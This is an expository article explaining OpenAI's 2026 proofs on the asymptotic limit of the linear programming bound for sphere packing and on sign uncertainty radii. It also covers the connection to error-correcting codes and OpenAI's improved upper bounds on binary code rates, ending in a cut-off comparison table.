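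The same functions give upper bounds on the two sign-uncertainty radii. The Fourier transform exchanges f₋ and f₊, so the difference f₊ − f₋ equals minus its own transform. This difference is zero at the origin and positive beyond R. For functions equal to their own transform, OpenAI used f₀ with the altered Gaussian in place of the plain one. The polynomial for f₀ is u² − 1 at height u, so f₀ is also positive beyond R. Both radii are therefore at most (1/π + o(1))√d.

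## Why can no function of this kind do better?

The construction produces auxiliary functions whose packing exponents come as close to 0.6044 as we like. To prove that the linear program cannot do better, OpenAI had to rule out every other auxiliary function. It converted each one into a function g that equals minus its own Fourier transform. It then proved that, for any c below 1/π and any large enough dimension d, g has a negative value somewhere beyond distance c√d.

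### Sign uncertainty

Suppose g equals its own Fourier transform and is zero at the origin. The integral of g over all of space is ĝ(0) = g(0) = 0, so g must be negative somewhere unless it is zero everywhere. We want to know how close to the origin all the negative values can be kept.

Bourgain, Clozel and Kahane raised this question in *Principe d'Heisenberg et fonctions positives* (2008) and connected it to zeta functions in number theory. They began with a function f and its transform f̂, each at most zero at the origin and nonnegative from some radius onwards. Rescaling f can make either radius as small as we like, but it enlarges the other by the same factor. They proved that the product of the two radii is greater than d/(2πe). In one dimension, the smallest possible product lies between 0.1687 and 0.41.

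The problem for pairs of functions reduces to the problem for a single function. We can rescale f until the two radii agree, add f̂, and then add enough of the Gaussian e^(−π|x|²) to raise the value at the origin to zero. The resulting function equals its own Fourier transform, and none of these steps increases the common radius.

*An optimal uncertainty principle in twelve dimensions via modular forms* (Cohn and Gonçalves, 2017) added the version in which g equals minus its own transform. The total of g is again zero, so the same tension arises. A₊(d) and A₋(d) denote the sign-uncertainty radii for the plus and minus cases. The solutions of the sphere packing problem in dimensions 1, 8 and 24 give A₋(1) = 1, A₋(8) = √2 and A₋(24) = 2.

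Theorem 1.2 in OpenAI's paper states that

A₊(d)/√d → 1/π and A₋(d)/√d → 1/π as d → ∞.

The functions built from the altered Gaussian already show that neither limit exceeds 1/π, which leaves the lower bounds to prove.

Although the limits agree, OpenAI also proved that A₊(d) is smaller than A₋(d) in every dimension. Given a function g for the minus case, define

(Tg)(x) = (d/4) ∫ t^(d/2−1) g(tx) dt,

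where t runs from 1 to infinity. This new function equals its own transform. Its value at x depends only on the values of g at distance |x| or more, so if g is nonnegative from radius R onwards, Tg is strictly positive at R and therefore also slightly inside it. This short argument fills a gap from 2017. Cohn and Gonçalves knew from the Kabatiansky–Levenshtein bound that A₋(d) is at most about 0.3195√d, but could not prove the same for A₊(d).

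### The exact answer in dimension 12

Dimension 12 is the only one in which anyone knows A₊ exactly. Cohn and Gonçalves proved that it is √2. Their lower bound uses a relative of Poisson summation. For every smooth, rapidly decaying function f of the distance in 12 dimensions,

f(0) − Σ c_j f(√(2j)) = −f̂(0) + Σ c_j f̂(√(2j)),

where j runs over 1, 2, 3 and so on. The coefficient c_j is 504 times the sum of the fifth powers of the divisors of j, so c₁ = 504 and c₂ = 504 × 33. The formula comes from a modular form, but Elkies showed that it is also a combination of the Poisson summation formulas for four lattices.

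If g equals its own transform and g(0) = 0, the formula reduces to Σ c_j g(√(2j)) = 0. If g were also nonnegative beyond some radius below √2, every term would be nonnegative, so g would have to be zero at √2, √4, √6 and so on. Stretching or squeezing g slightly leads to the same conclusion, so g would be zero on a small interval around each of these radii. Far from the origin, the radii are so close together that the intervals overlap. Both g and its transform would then be zero outside some ball, which is impossible unless g is zero everywhere.

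For the upper bound, Cohn and Gonçalves used Viazovska's method to build a function that changes sign at √2 and touches zero at √4, √6, √8 and so on. Viazovska needed computer arithmetic to check the signs of her function, but the positivity of this one is clear from its formula.

Cohn and Gonçalves proved that A₊(28) is below 1.98541. This rules out A₊(28) = A₋(24) = 2, which was a natural guess because A₊(12) = A₋(8).

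### From an auxiliary function to g

Let f be any auxiliary function, with f ≤ 0 at distances of 1 or more, f̂ ≥ 0 everywhere and f̂(0) > 0. The conversion takes two steps.

1. Rescale f so that it agrees with its transform at the origin. Put a = (f̂(0)/f(0))^(1/d) and h(x) = f(ax). The transform of h is ĥ(ξ) = a^(−d) f̂(ξ/a), so ĥ(0) = f(0) = h(0).
2. Subtract, setting g = ĥ − h. Taking the transform swaps h and ĥ, so ĝ = −g, and g(0) = 0. When |x| ≥ 1/a, h is at most zero and ĥ is at least zero, so g is nonnegative.

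The function g cannot be zero everywhere. If it were, h and ĥ would be equal, and both would be zero beyond 1/a because one is nonpositive there and the other is nonnegative.

It follows that 1/a is at least A₋(d). Since f(0)/f̂(0) = (1/a)^d, the density bound from f is v_d(R/2)^d with R = 1/a. A lower bound on A₋(d) therefore limits how small a density bound any auxiliary function can give.

The simple example in dimension 8, a Gaussian times 1 − π|x|²/5, illustrates the conversion. It is nonpositive from radius 1.262 onwards and has f(0)/f̂(0) = 5. Rescaling multiplies that radius by 5^(1/8), or 1.223, so g is nonnegative from radius 1.543 onwards. This is 9 per cent larger than the least possible radius in dimension 8, which is √2, or 1.414. The eighth power of the ratio between these two radii is about 2, so this function's bound, 0.509, is about twice the density of the E8 packing.

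### Half of the mass

The mass of g in a region is the integral of |g| over that region, with g scaled so that its total mass is 1. Because g integrates to zero, its positive and negative parts each have mass 1/2. If g is nonnegative from radius R onwards, the negative part lies inside the ball of radius R. To prove that R is at least some value r, it is therefore enough to show that a ball of radius less than r cannot contain half of the mass.

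Bourgain and colleagues used the simple estimate that |g| is at most 1 everywhere, which holds because the value of g at any point is a sum of waves with total strength ∫|ĝ| = 1. A ball that holds mass 1/2 must then have volume at least 1/2, which gives R ≥ 0.2419√d. Cohn and Gonçalves obtained the same bound for the minus case. For sphere packing, this bound implies only that the linear program's packing exponent is at most 1, which already followed from the trivial limit of 2^(−d).

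The estimate is wasteful because |g| would have to be close to its maximum throughout the ball. Edwin (2025), in *Fourier inequalities and sign uncertainty*, replaced the maximum of |g| with the integral of g². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the mass in a ball is at most the ball's volume times ∫g². Edwin proved that

∫g² ≤ (2/e)^(d/2)

when the total mass is 1. The ball's volume must therefore be at least (1/4)(e/2)^(d/2), and R is at least √d/(2√π), or 0.2821√d, in every dimension from 5 upwards. This lowered the limit on the packing exponent to 0.7787, a rate that Torquato and Stillinger had already reached by another route. Until August 2026, then, the linear program's true exponent could have been anywhere from 0.5991 to 0.7787.

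### Interpolating across a strip

OpenAI's Proposition 3.1 gives a much stronger estimate of the mass. For every c below 1/π there are positive constants C and γ such that, in every sufficiently large dimension,

mass of g within distance c√d of the origin ≤ C e^(−γd).

The constants are the same for every smooth, rapidly decaying g that depends only on the distance, equals plus or minus its own transform, and is zero at the origin. The proof again uses the Mellin transform. Put R = c√d and define

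Z(t) = ∫ g(x) (R/|x|)^(d/2+it) dx

for complex numbers t = s + iσd/2, where s is any real number and σ runs from −1 to 1. These values of t fill a horizontal strip. The factor that multiplies g(x) has size (R/|x|)^((1−σ)d/2).

On the upper edge, where σ = 1, this size is 1, so |Z| is at most the total mass of g, which is also 1.

On the lower edge the size is (R/|x|)^d, which is enormous near the origin, so this direct estimate fails. But the Mellin identity that encodes the Fourier transform links each point of the lower edge to a point of the upper edge, where |Z| ≤ 1. When d is even, the result is

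|Z(y − id/2)| ≤ (πR²)^(d/2) / ∏ √(k² + y²/4),

with k running from 0 to d/2 − 1. At y = 0 the right-hand side is infinite because the factor with k = 0 vanishes. Z itself stays finite there, since the matching value on the upper edge is ∫g = 0.

To compare this bound with an exponential in d, write y = du. Taking the logarithm and dividing by d/2 gives approximately

log(2πc²) − ∫ log √(x² + u²) dx,

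where x runs from 0 to 1.

The next step is to bound Z between the edges. Since Z is a smooth function of a complex variable, log |Z| is never larger than the harmonic function with the same edge values. A harmonic function behaves like the steady temperature in a metal plate, so its value at an inside point is a weighted average of the temperatures along the edges. At height σ, the upper edge has total weight (1 + σ)/2 and the lower edge has (1 − σ)/2. The upper edge contributes at most log 1 = 0. What remains is

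log |Z| ≤ ((1 − σ)/2) · (d/2) · (log(2πc²) + J_σ) + smaller terms,

where J_σ is the weighted average of −∫ log √(x² + u²) dx over the lower edge.

As σ approaches 1, the weights on the lower edge, rescaled to add up to 1, approach (π/4)/cosh²(πu/2). With these weights, log √(x² + u²) averages to ψ((x + 1)/2) + log 2, where ψ is the derivative of log Γ. Integrating over x from 0 to 1 gives

2 log Γ(1) − 2 log Γ(1/2) + log 2 = −log π + log 2,

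because Γ(1/2) = √π. J_σ therefore tends to log(π/2), and the rate in the bound tends to

log(2πc²) + log(π/2) = log(π²c²).

This is negative exactly when c is below 1/π. For instance, it is −0.053 at c = 0.31 and +0.072 at c = 0.33.

For a given c below 1/π, we can stop at a height slightly below the upper edge, where the rate is still negative. On the middle line of the strip, the rate is negative only for c below 0.3065. This threshold rises to 0.3155 halfway from the middle line to the upper edge, and to 0.3182 nine tenths of the way. But as the height increases, the factor (1 − σ)/2 shrinks and the exponential decay becomes slower.

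Finally, the inverse Mellin formula converts the bound on Z into a bound on g. It rebuilds g from the values of Z along the chosen line, and inside the ball it includes a factor (|x|/R)^((1−σ)d/2), which is less than 1. Adding up over the ball gives

mass within R ≤ (1/(π(1 − σ)d)) ∫ |Z(s + iσd/2)| ds.

The bound on |Z| is largest at s = 0 and decays at large |s| like a power of |s| whose exponent grows with d, so the integral is exponentially small too. For c = 0.3, the best choice of height makes the mass decay at least as fast as about e^(−0.015d), ignoring factors that matter less in high dimensions.

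### The contradiction

Suppose g is nonnegative at every distance of at least c√d from the origin, for some c below 1/π. Half of its mass then lies within that distance. By the proposition, the mass there is at most C e^(−γd), which is below one half for large d, so no such g exists. OpenAI extended this to all integrable functions by averaging over rotations and approximating with smooth functions. Both radii are therefore at least (1/π − o(1))√d, which completes the proof of Theorem 1.2.

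Every auxiliary function yields a function g of this kind, so the auxiliary function's radius R = 1/a is at least (1/π − o(1))√d. Substituting this bound into v_d(R/2)^d gives LP_d ≥ (0.6577 − o(1))^d, which is the remaining half of Theorem 1.1.

*Fourier inequalities and sign uncertainty II* (Edwin, 2026) uses OpenAI's strip argument to find the limit of the earlier method. It shows that, as the dimension grows, the best possible constant in the inequality for ∫g² shrinks by a factor of √2·e^(−2G/π) ≈ 0.789 per dimension, where G ≈ 0.91597 is Catalan's constant. With this constant, the Cauchy–Schwarz argument proves R ≥ 0.3065√d. The middle line of OpenAI's strip, which Edwin used to bound ∫g², gives the same threshold. Estimating through ∫g² therefore cannot give the coefficient 1/π, even with the best constant.

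| Lower bound on the radius | R/√d | Resulting limit on the linear program's exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Bourgain and colleagues; Cohn and Gonçalves | 0.2419 | 1 |
| Edwin, 2025 | 0.2821 | 0.7787 |
| Edwin's method with the best constant, 2026 | 0.3065 | 0.6587 |
| OpenAI, 2026 | 0.3183 | 0.6044 |

### Why low-degree polynomials got stuck

Before 2026, mathematicians also knew the limit for Gaussians multiplied by low-degree polynomials, the functions used in most numerical work. In *Sign uncertainty principles and low-degree polynomials* (2022; journal publication 2024), Cohn, Dong and Gonçalves proved that if the degree of the polynomial p grows more slowly than d, the last sign change is at (1 − o(1))√(d/(2π)) or beyond.

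The proof takes less than a page. Since the function has total zero, the polynomial p integrates to zero against a certain positive weight. Gauss quadrature, a classical rule, replaces this integral with a sum of the values of p at a few fixed points, each multiplied by a positive number. Since the sum is zero, p either takes both signs at these points or is zero at all of them. If it is zero at all of them, it must change sign at one, because it has too few roots to touch zero at every point without crossing it. In both cases, p changes sign at or beyond the smallest point, which corresponds to |x| ≈ √(d/(2π)) when the degree is small compared with d.

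The same argument shows that reaching √d/π takes a degree of at least about 0.052d. Cohn and colleagues thought this bound was far too low, and conjectured from the 2020 numerical data that the ratio of degree to dimension must grow without limit.

### Bounds in particular dimensions

OpenAI doesn't state the dimension from which either its upper or its lower bound holds. Edwin's second paper gives explicit lower bounds on both radii for 40 dimensions from 4 to 100. Edwin starts by writing ∫f² as a double integral of f(x)f̂(y)k(|x||y|), where k is the average of a wave over all directions. The constant in the inequality is then at most the largest value of |k|, but that is 1, which is too large to be useful. Some other functions contribute exactly zero to the double integral for every f, so subtracting them from k doesn't change it. Edwin used a computer to choose combinations of these functions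 that make the largest remaining absolute value as small as possible, and certified the results.

The table compares some of these lower bounds with the best radii that Cohn and Gonçalves listed. The listed radii are upper bounds and are exact where the table shows √2 or 2.

| Dimension | Edwin's lower bound on both radii | A₊, best known upper bound | A₋, best known upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
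| 8 | 0.9165 | 1.2173 | √2 |
| 12 | 1.1266 | √2 | 1.5879 |
| 20 | 1.4452 | 1.7288 | 1.8754 |
| 24 | 1.5783 | 1.8624 | 2 |
| 28 | 1.6998 | 1.9854 | 2.1157 |

The lower bounds on the radius are well below the true values in these dimensions, and the gap widens when we convert them into densities, because the radius is raised to the power of the dimension. In dimension 24, the lower bound is 1.5783 and the true value is 2, so the lower bound does not rule out a density bound about 290 times smaller than LP₂₄.

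There is a new explicit upper bound as well. Lee (2026), in *Positive quasimodular forms and the sign uncertainty principle*, proved one for A₊(d) in every dimension divisible by 4, using functions related to Viazovska's. Edwin quotes it as

A₊(d) ≤ √(2⌊d/16⌋ + 2),

where ⌊d/16⌋ is d/16 rounded down. In dimension 12 this gives the exact value, √2. In high dimensions it is about 0.354√d, which is better than the 0.399√d from low-degree polynomials but not as good as OpenAI's limit. In dimension 100, Lee's bound is 3.742 and Edwin's lower bound is 3.1176, so A₊(100) lies between them.

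Edwin's figure for dimension 100 also applies to A₋, so no auxiliary function can give a density bound below about 4.5 × 10⁻²¹ in that dimension. The trivial limit, 2^(−100), is nearly six billion times smaller.

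## What do sphere packings have to do with error-correcting codes?

An error-correcting code is a list of permitted messages that differ enough for a receiver to tell them apart after noise has altered them. If we treat each message as a point, the points must be far apart, like the centers of the spheres in a packing. Results in each subject have long been useful in the other. According to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Discover New Way for Spheres to ‘Kiss’*, John Leech built the Leech lattice in 1967 from a code that NASA later used to communicate with its Voyager probes.

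### Messages as points

Suppose we want to send "yes" or "no" over a channel that sometimes flips a bit. In Scientific American's *Why You Should Care about High-Dimensional Sphere Packing*, Evelyn Lamb suggests sending 111 for "yes" and 000 for "no". A receiver who gets 101 can assume that one bit flipped and read it as "yes". If two bits flip, the receiver gets the wrong answer.

The three bits are coordinates, so the eight possible strings are the corners of a cube. The two codewords, 111 and 000, are at opposite corners, and each flipped bit moves the message along one edge. The receiver decodes by choosing the nearest codeword.

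The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of places where they differ, and a code's minimum distance is the smallest Hamming distance between any two of its codewords. The ball of radius e around a codeword contains every string within distance e of it. If the minimum distance is at least 2e + 1, the balls around different codewords don't overlap, so a message with up to e flipped bits is still closer to the original codeword than to any other, and the receiver can always recover the original.

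### A code that fills its space

The 7-bit Hamming code carries four bits of data and corrects any single error. Number the positions 1 to 7 and put the data in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. Then choose the bits in positions 1, 2 and 4 so that each of these groups contains an even number of ones:

- positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

For example, the data 1011 becomes the codeword 0110011. If the sixth bit flips, the receiver gets 0110001. The first group still has an even number of ones, but the second and third now have an odd number. Those two groups begin at positions 2 and 4, and 2 + 4 = 6, so the receiver flips the sixth bit back. This works for every position because each position belongs to exactly those groups whose first positions add up to it.

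Adding two different codewords bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, gives another codeword, which has a 1 wherever the two differ. This sum can't have exactly one 1, because some group would then contain an odd number of 1s. It can't have exactly two either, because no two positions belong to exactly the same groups, so some group would contain only one of them. The minimum distance is therefore at least three, meaning any two codewords differ in at least three places, and the balls of radius 1 around them don't overlap.

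Each ball contains eight strings, the codeword itself and the seven strings that differ from it in one place. There are 16 codewords, and 16 × 8 = 128 = 2⁷, so the balls fill the whole space of 7-bit strings. The size of the balls also gives an upper bound of 128/8 = 16 codewords for any 7-bit code that corrects every single-bit error.

Because the balls leave no gaps, two flipped bits always put the message in the wrong ball. If each bit flips independently with probability 1 per cent, two or more flips occur in about 0.2 per cent of blocks. Without the code, four data bits would arrive with at least one error 3.9 per cent of the time.

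### From a binary code to the E8 lattice

A method called Construction A turns a binary code, whose codewords are corners of a cube, into a sphere packing in ordinary space. Cook's *Hadamard Codes and Sphere Packing* takes the method from John Conway and Neil Sloane. The construction starts with a code of length n that has M codewords and minimum distance m. Each point with integer coordinates gives a binary string, with 0 for each even coordinate and 1 for each odd one. If that string is a codeword, the construction centers a ball at the point.

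If two different centres give the same codeword, their coordinates differ by even numbers, so they are at least 2 apart. If they give different codewords, at least m of their coordinates differ by an odd number, so they are at least √m apart. The balls can therefore have radius 1 or √m/2, whichever is smaller. Each cube of side 2 holds M centres on average, so with radius ρ the density is

v_n ρ^n · M/2^n.

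To get the E8 lattice, add an eighth bit to every codeword of the Hamming code so that the total number of ones is even. There are still 16 codewords. Two codewords that differed in three places now differ in four, so the minimum distance is 4 and the balls have radius 1. The density is

v₈ · 16/256 = (π⁴/24)/16 = π⁴/384,

which is the greatest possible density in dimension 8. The packing is the same E8 lattice as before, rotated and enlarged by a factor of √2. We can also count the balls that touch the one at the origin. Fourteen codewords have exactly four ones, and each gives 2⁴ centres with coordinates ±1 in those places. Another 16 centres have a single coordinate ±2 and zeros elsewhere, which makes 240 neighbours in total.

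A perfect binary code doesn't necessarily give a good packing. Construction A turns the original 7-bit Hamming code, which is perfect, into a packing with density 0.216 in dimension 7. If we keep only the eight codewords with an even number of ones, the minimum distance of the code rises from 3 to 4. The new packing has half as many centres, but its balls are enough larger that the density rises to 0.295.

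An upper bound on packings can give an upper bound on codes in the same way. Viazovska's theorem implies that no 8-bit code with minimum distance 4 has more than 16 codewords, since a larger one would give a packing denser than E8. But this method gives no useful bound for long codes. The packing always has centres that differ by 2 in a single coordinate, so the balls can't have a radius above 1, however large the code's minimum distance is. In high dimensions, balls of that size fill almost none of the space. The resulting limit on the number of codewords then exceeds 2^n, the total number of n-bit strings, so OpenAI needed a separate proof for its new bounds on long binary codes.

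### Signals and Gaussian noise

A radio signal is a continuous wave, but we can describe a stretch of it by a list of measurements. Plus Magazine's *communication and ball packing* explains that Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, treated such a list as a single point, so a signal with 1,000 measurements becomes a point in 1,000-dimensional space. The dimension is the number of measurements in the block that the receiver decodes together.

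In the standard model, noise adds an independent Gaussian error with mean square N to each of the n numbers in a block. When n is large, the total displacement is close to √(nN), so the received point lies close to the surface of a ball of that radius around the codeword. The displacement typically varies by about 2 per cent when n is 1,000, compared with more than 20 per cent when n is 10.

The transmitter's power is limited too. If the mean square of the transmitted numbers is at most P, every codeword lies within √(nP) of the origin, and nearly every received point lies within about √(n(P + N)). Dividing the volume of that large ball by the volume of a noise ball gives

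((P + N)/N)^(n/2)

as a rough limit on the number of codewords. Each transmitted number can then carry at most ½ log₂(1 + P/N) bits. If the signal is 15 times as strong as the noise, that is 2 bits per number. Shannon proved that this is the exact limit, called the channel's capacity, and that codes can come as close to it as we like while the chance of a decoding error tends to zero.

In codes that nearly reach capacity, the noise-sized balls around the codewords must overlap, so they don't form a sphere packing. Their total volume is almost that of the available space, and no packing in high dimensions is nearly that dense. But just below capacity, the overlaps make up only a tiny share of each ball when the dimension n is large, so random noise rarely moves the signal into one.

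Shannon chose codewords at random and showed that the average code works well, so some code must be at least that good. TU Berlin's *Packing Bounds and Viazovska's Theorems* compares this argument to the proof that dense lattice packings exist, which averages the density over random lattices. Random lattices can also reach the capacity of this channel. A typical random lattice has packing density around 2^(−n), so its non-overlapping balls have about half the radius of the noise balls at capacity. The noise therefore usually moves the signal about twice as far as the distance within which correct decoding is guaranteed, but the receiver still almost always decodes it correctly.

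In this model, if an engineer insists on recovering from every displacement of length up to √(nN), the balls cannot overlap. For long blocks and a signal much stronger than the noise, the number of bits lost per transmitted number is the packing exponent. Making up for a loss of α bits takes 2^(2α) times the power. The 1978 bound implied that this guarantee requires at least 2.29 times the power Shannon's codes need, and OpenAI's bound raises that to 2.31. The best packings known to exist in high dimensions would need about 4 times the power.

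### What deployed codes are designed for

Binary codes have the same two standards of reliability. Richard Hamming's standard requires a code to correct every pattern of up to a certain number of errors, and that number depends on the code's minimum distance. Shannon's requires a small chance of failure when errors occur at random. Alrabiah and Guruswami (2026) call the two models "not interchangeable" in *Binary code rate bounds via classical-quantum channels*, because a code that handles almost all error patterns can still fail on a few rare ones.

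Codes can carry much more data when errors are random than when an adversary chooses them. Suppose a quarter of the bits flip. If they flip at random, the capacity formula gives a limit of about 189 bits of data per 1,000 transmitted. If an adversary chooses which bits to flip, the share of transmitted bits that carry data must fall to zero as the blocks get longer. But if the receiver may return a short list of candidate messages instead of a single one, codes can come close to the random-error capacity even against an adversary.

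Most modern communication codes follow Shannon's standard. Low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes use parity groups like those in the Hamming code, but with thousands of bits in a block and only a few in each group. The decoder estimates how likely each bit is to be 1, then repeatedly revises the estimates by checking them against the groups. The quantum-computing company QuEra says that 5G, Wi-Fi and deep-space links use these codes and operate near the Shannon limit.

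Minimum distance can matter little under random noise. Polar codes, which 5G uses for control signals, have a fast decoder and approach capacity on many standard channels as the blocks grow. But their minimum distance grows only roughly as the square root of the block length, so the number of errors they are guaranteed to correct, as a fraction of the block length, shrinks towards zero.

Minimum distance does matter in some systems. NASA's Mariner 9 spacecraft sent photos from Mars in 1971 with a code that turned six bits into 32. Any two codewords differed in at least 16 places, so the code could correct any seven errors in a codeword. In systems that need an extremely low error rate, codewords that are unusually close together can cause most of the remaining failures. CDs use Reed–Solomon codes, which work with bytes instead of bits and already have the greatest minimum distance possible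 for their length and amount of data.

### Did OpenAI crack the mathematics behind text messages?

Sphere packing has applications in digital communication, as Murtagh's article says. Text messages, CDs and files in the cloud all rely on error correction, according to Quanta Magazine's *‘Magical’ Error Correction Scheme Proved Inherently Inefficient* (2024). But the headline on Murtagh's article, which credits OpenAI with cracking the mathematics that keeps texts "from turning to gibberish", greatly overstates the new bound's connection to these applications.

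For random noise, Shannon already found the exact limit, and deployed codes come close to it. OpenAI's theorem concerns the stricter guarantee that balls never overlap, so it doesn't change Shannon's limit. It also gives no bound for a block of any particular length.

An upper bound also supplies no codewords or decoder, though it can save engineers from searching for a code that doesn't exist. *Three Improved Lower Bounds for Binary Error-Correcting Codes* (Ota, Osa and Harada, 2026) presents new codes. One has 84 codewords of length 22, any two of which differ in at least nine places, so it can correct any four errors. The previous record of 80 codewords had stood for 21 years. The gain is only about 0.07 bits per block, and a practical system would also need a fast way to encode and decode.

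Devices also use sphere packings as quantizers, which round a list of measurements to the nearest sphere centre when converting an analogue signal to digital form. According to the Error Correction Zoo, the aim of a quantizer is to minimise the average rounding error. This is a different problem from maximising density.

The solutions in dimensions 8 and 24 had no practical effect on codes either. Lamb explained in Scientific American that researchers already knew the best densities to within a tiny fraction of a per cent, so anyone using packings in those dimensions was already using the right ones. But Lamb hoped new approaches to sphere packing would eventually improve communication in other dimensions.

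OpenAI made no claim about communication devices when it announced the results. The accompanying bounds on binary codes are closer to digital communication than the packing theorem is. In *Comments on the recent improvements of the MRRW bounds*, the coding theorist Alexander Barg (2026) calls them "a small but conceptually important improvement" and attributes their importance to a new method of proof. Any practical benefit would have to come from later work that turns such methods into better codes or decoders.

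## What did OpenAI prove about codes?

The second chapter of OpenAI's collection lowers the upper bounds on binary and spherical codes by exponential factors. Both improvements use the same new way of building the functions that Delsarte's method needs. The spherical version also gives a second proof of the packing exponent 0.6044.

### Rate, distance and the older bounds

A binary code with M codewords of length n has rate (log₂ M)/n, which is the share of its bits that carry data. Its relative distance δ is the minimum distance divided by n. The 7-bit Hamming code, for example, has rate 4/7 and relative distance 3/7.

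Let R(δ) be the highest rate that codes with relative distance δ can maintain as n grows. R(δ) is zero when δ is ½ or more, so the open question is its value for δ between 0 and ½.

The best lower bound comes from the same argument as the density 2^(−d) for packings. Once no more codewords fit, the balls of radius δn around them cover all 2ⁿ strings. Each ball contains about 2^(H(δ)n) strings, where

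H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

is the binary entropy function. The code therefore has at least about 2^((1−H(δ))n) codewords, and R(δ) ≥ 1 − H(δ). This is the Gilbert–Varshamov bound, from papers of 1952 and 1957. At δ = 0.1 it guarantees a rate of 0.531. Alrabiah and Guruswami mention a later improvement by a factor of about n in the number of codewords, which is too small to change the rate. In November, *Graph-Theoretic Approaches to Coding Bounds via Coset Graphs* (2026) still listed Gilbert–Varshamov as the best asymptotic lower bound.

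In 1977 McEliece, Rodemich, Rumsey and Welch proved two upper bounds with Delsarte's linear program. The first MRRW bound is

R(δ) ≤ H(½ − √(δ(1 − δ))).

At δ = 0.1 the square root is 0.3, so the bound is H(0.2), or about 0.722.

The second MRRW bound applies the method to codewords that all have the same number of ones. Flipping the same positions in every codeword leaves all the distances unchanged, and some choice of positions puts at least an average share of the codewords into any given layer of the cube. A bound for one layer therefore gives a bound for the whole code. Optimising over the layers gives

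R(δ) ≤ min [1 + g(τ²) − g(τ² + 2δτ + 2δ)], with g(v) = H((1 − √(1 − v))/2),

where τ runs from 0 to 1 − 2δ. At δ = 0.1 this is 0.693. Barg notes that the second bound is stronger than the first for δ below about 0.273 and equal to it above that. So until August 2026, mathematicians knew only that the best long codes with δ = 0.1 carry between 531 and 693 bits of data per 1,000 transmitted.

### From a vector to a subspace

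The proofs use functions on the set of n-bit strings. If we write the bits as +1 and −1, each set of positions has a parity function, which is the product of the bits in those positions. Every function on the strings is a linear combination of these 2ⁿ parity functions. Level i consists of the linear combinations of parity functions for sets of i positions, so its dimension is the binomial coefficient C(n, i).

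In 2006, Barg and Nogin published a proof of the first MRRW bound that uses the levels from 0 up to some L and assigns a unit vector to each codeword x. If we relabel the bits so that x becomes the all-ones string, each of these levels has exactly one direction that stays fixed under every permutation of the positions. The vector for x is a weighted combination of these directions. Codewords that are far apart get nearly perpendicular vectors, and a space of dimension D has room for only a limited number of such vectors.

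OpenAI attached a whole subspace to each codeword instead. Choose a degree k, and take the combinations of k-position parity functions whose coefficients satisfy a balance condition: for any k − 1 positions, the coefficients of all the k-sets that contain them add up to zero. When k = 1, these are the combinations of single bits whose coefficients total zero, a space of dimension n − 1. In general the dimension is

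d_E = C(n, k) − C(n, k − 1).

Every level from k to n − k contains a copy of this space. For each codeword x, OpenAI combined the copies in levels k to L into one subspace of dimension d_E. Any symmetry of the cube that maps x to another codeword y also maps the subspace at x to the subspace at y, so the overlap between two subspaces depends only on the Hamming distance between their codewords.

That last property keeps the proof within Delsarte's method, which uses only distances between pairs of points. Bachoc and Vallentin had used similar spaces in 2008 to bound spherical codes, but they held the base point fixed, so they had to consider three points at a time.

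### The bound, term by term

The moving subspaces lead to the inequality

|C| ≤ ((1 − s)/(Λ − s)) · (D/d_E).

- |C| is the number of codewords.
- s = 1 − 2δ expresses the distance requirement. For two strings x and y, let t(x, y) be 1 minus twice the share of positions where they differ. Then t = 1 for identical strings, and t ≤ s for two different codewords.
- D is the total dimension of the levels from k to L.
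- d_E is the dimension of the subspace at each codeword.
- Λ is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix with one row for each level. Multiplying a parity function by a single bit adds a position to its set or removes one, so the function moves up or down a level. The matrix records the strength of these moves. The bound needs Λ to be greater than s.

If the subspaces were all at right angles to one another, at most D/d_E of them would fit. The fraction in front accounts for their overlaps, and it does not grow with n as long as Λ stays bounded away from s.

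The proof again estimates one sum in two ways. Let K(x, y) measure the overlap of the subspaces at x and y. K is never negative and equals d_E when x = y. The proof adds up (t − s)K over all ordered pairs of codewords. Pairs of different codewords contribute at most zero because t ≤ s, so for N codewords the sum is at most N(1 − s)d_E.

For the other estimate, OpenAI showed that (t − Λ)K always has a nonnegative sum over pairs, because the sum is the squared length of a certain combination of matrices. The sum of (t − s)K is therefore at least (Λ − s) times the sum of K. To bound the sum of K, add up the N projections onto the subspaces. The result is a matrix with D eigenvalues that total N·d_E, and the sum of K equals the sum of their squares. That sum is smallest when the eigenvalues are all equal, so it is at least N²d_E²/D. Together the estimates give

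(Λ − s)N²d_E²/D ≤ N(1 − s)d_E,

which rearranges to the bound.

### Why large subspaces help

A larger k makes d_E larger, which strengthens the bound, but it also makes Λ smaller. To keep Λ above s, we have to include more levels, which makes D larger. The bound improves overall only if d_E grows faster than D.

Suppose L is about an and k is about bn. As n grows, D is about 2^(H(a)n), d_E is about 2^(H(b)n), and

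Λ → 2(a − b)(1 − a − b)/√(a(1 − a)).

The rate is therefore at most H(a) − H(b) for any a and b that keep this limit above 1 − 2δ. When b = 0, the subspaces are lines, and the best choice of a gives the first MRRW bound exactly.

For δ = 0.2, Λ has to exceed 0.6. With b = 0, we need a = 0.1, and the bound is H(0.1) = 0.469. With b = 0.0082, a has to rise to about 0.12. This raises H(a) to 0.529, but H(b) is 0.069, so the bound falls to 0.461. In a code of length 1,000, each codeword gets a subspace of roughly 2⁶⁹ dimensions instead of a line, while the surrounding space grows only from about 2⁴⁶⁹ to 2⁵²⁹ dimensions.

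The same trade improves the bound at every δ. Near b = 0, the required increase in a is proportional to b, so H(a) rises by only a constant times b. The reduction H(b) is about b log₂(1/b), which exceeds any fixed multiple of b when b is small enough.

This construction beats the first MRRW bound everywhere, but at δ = 0.1 it gives 0.700, which is weaker than the second MRRW bound's 0.693. OpenAI therefore built a version for strings with a fixed number of ones. Each codeword splits the positions into its ones and its zeros, and the attached subspace combines a balanced space on each part. The smaller of the two constructions' bounds is strictly below the second MRRW bound for every δ between 0 and ½.

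### The size of the gain

OpenAI proved the strict inequality but gave no table of values. *The Honeycomb Framework for Code Bounds* (Gay, Jeronimo and Liu, 2026) computes the upper bounds in this table. The last column shows how many times smaller the new bound is than the second MRRW bound at length 1,000, comparing only the leading terms.

| δ | Gilbert–Varshamov | First MRRW | Second MRRW | OpenAI | Factor at length 1,000 |
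|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.7136 | 0.85824 | 0.82514 | 0.82511 | 1.02 |
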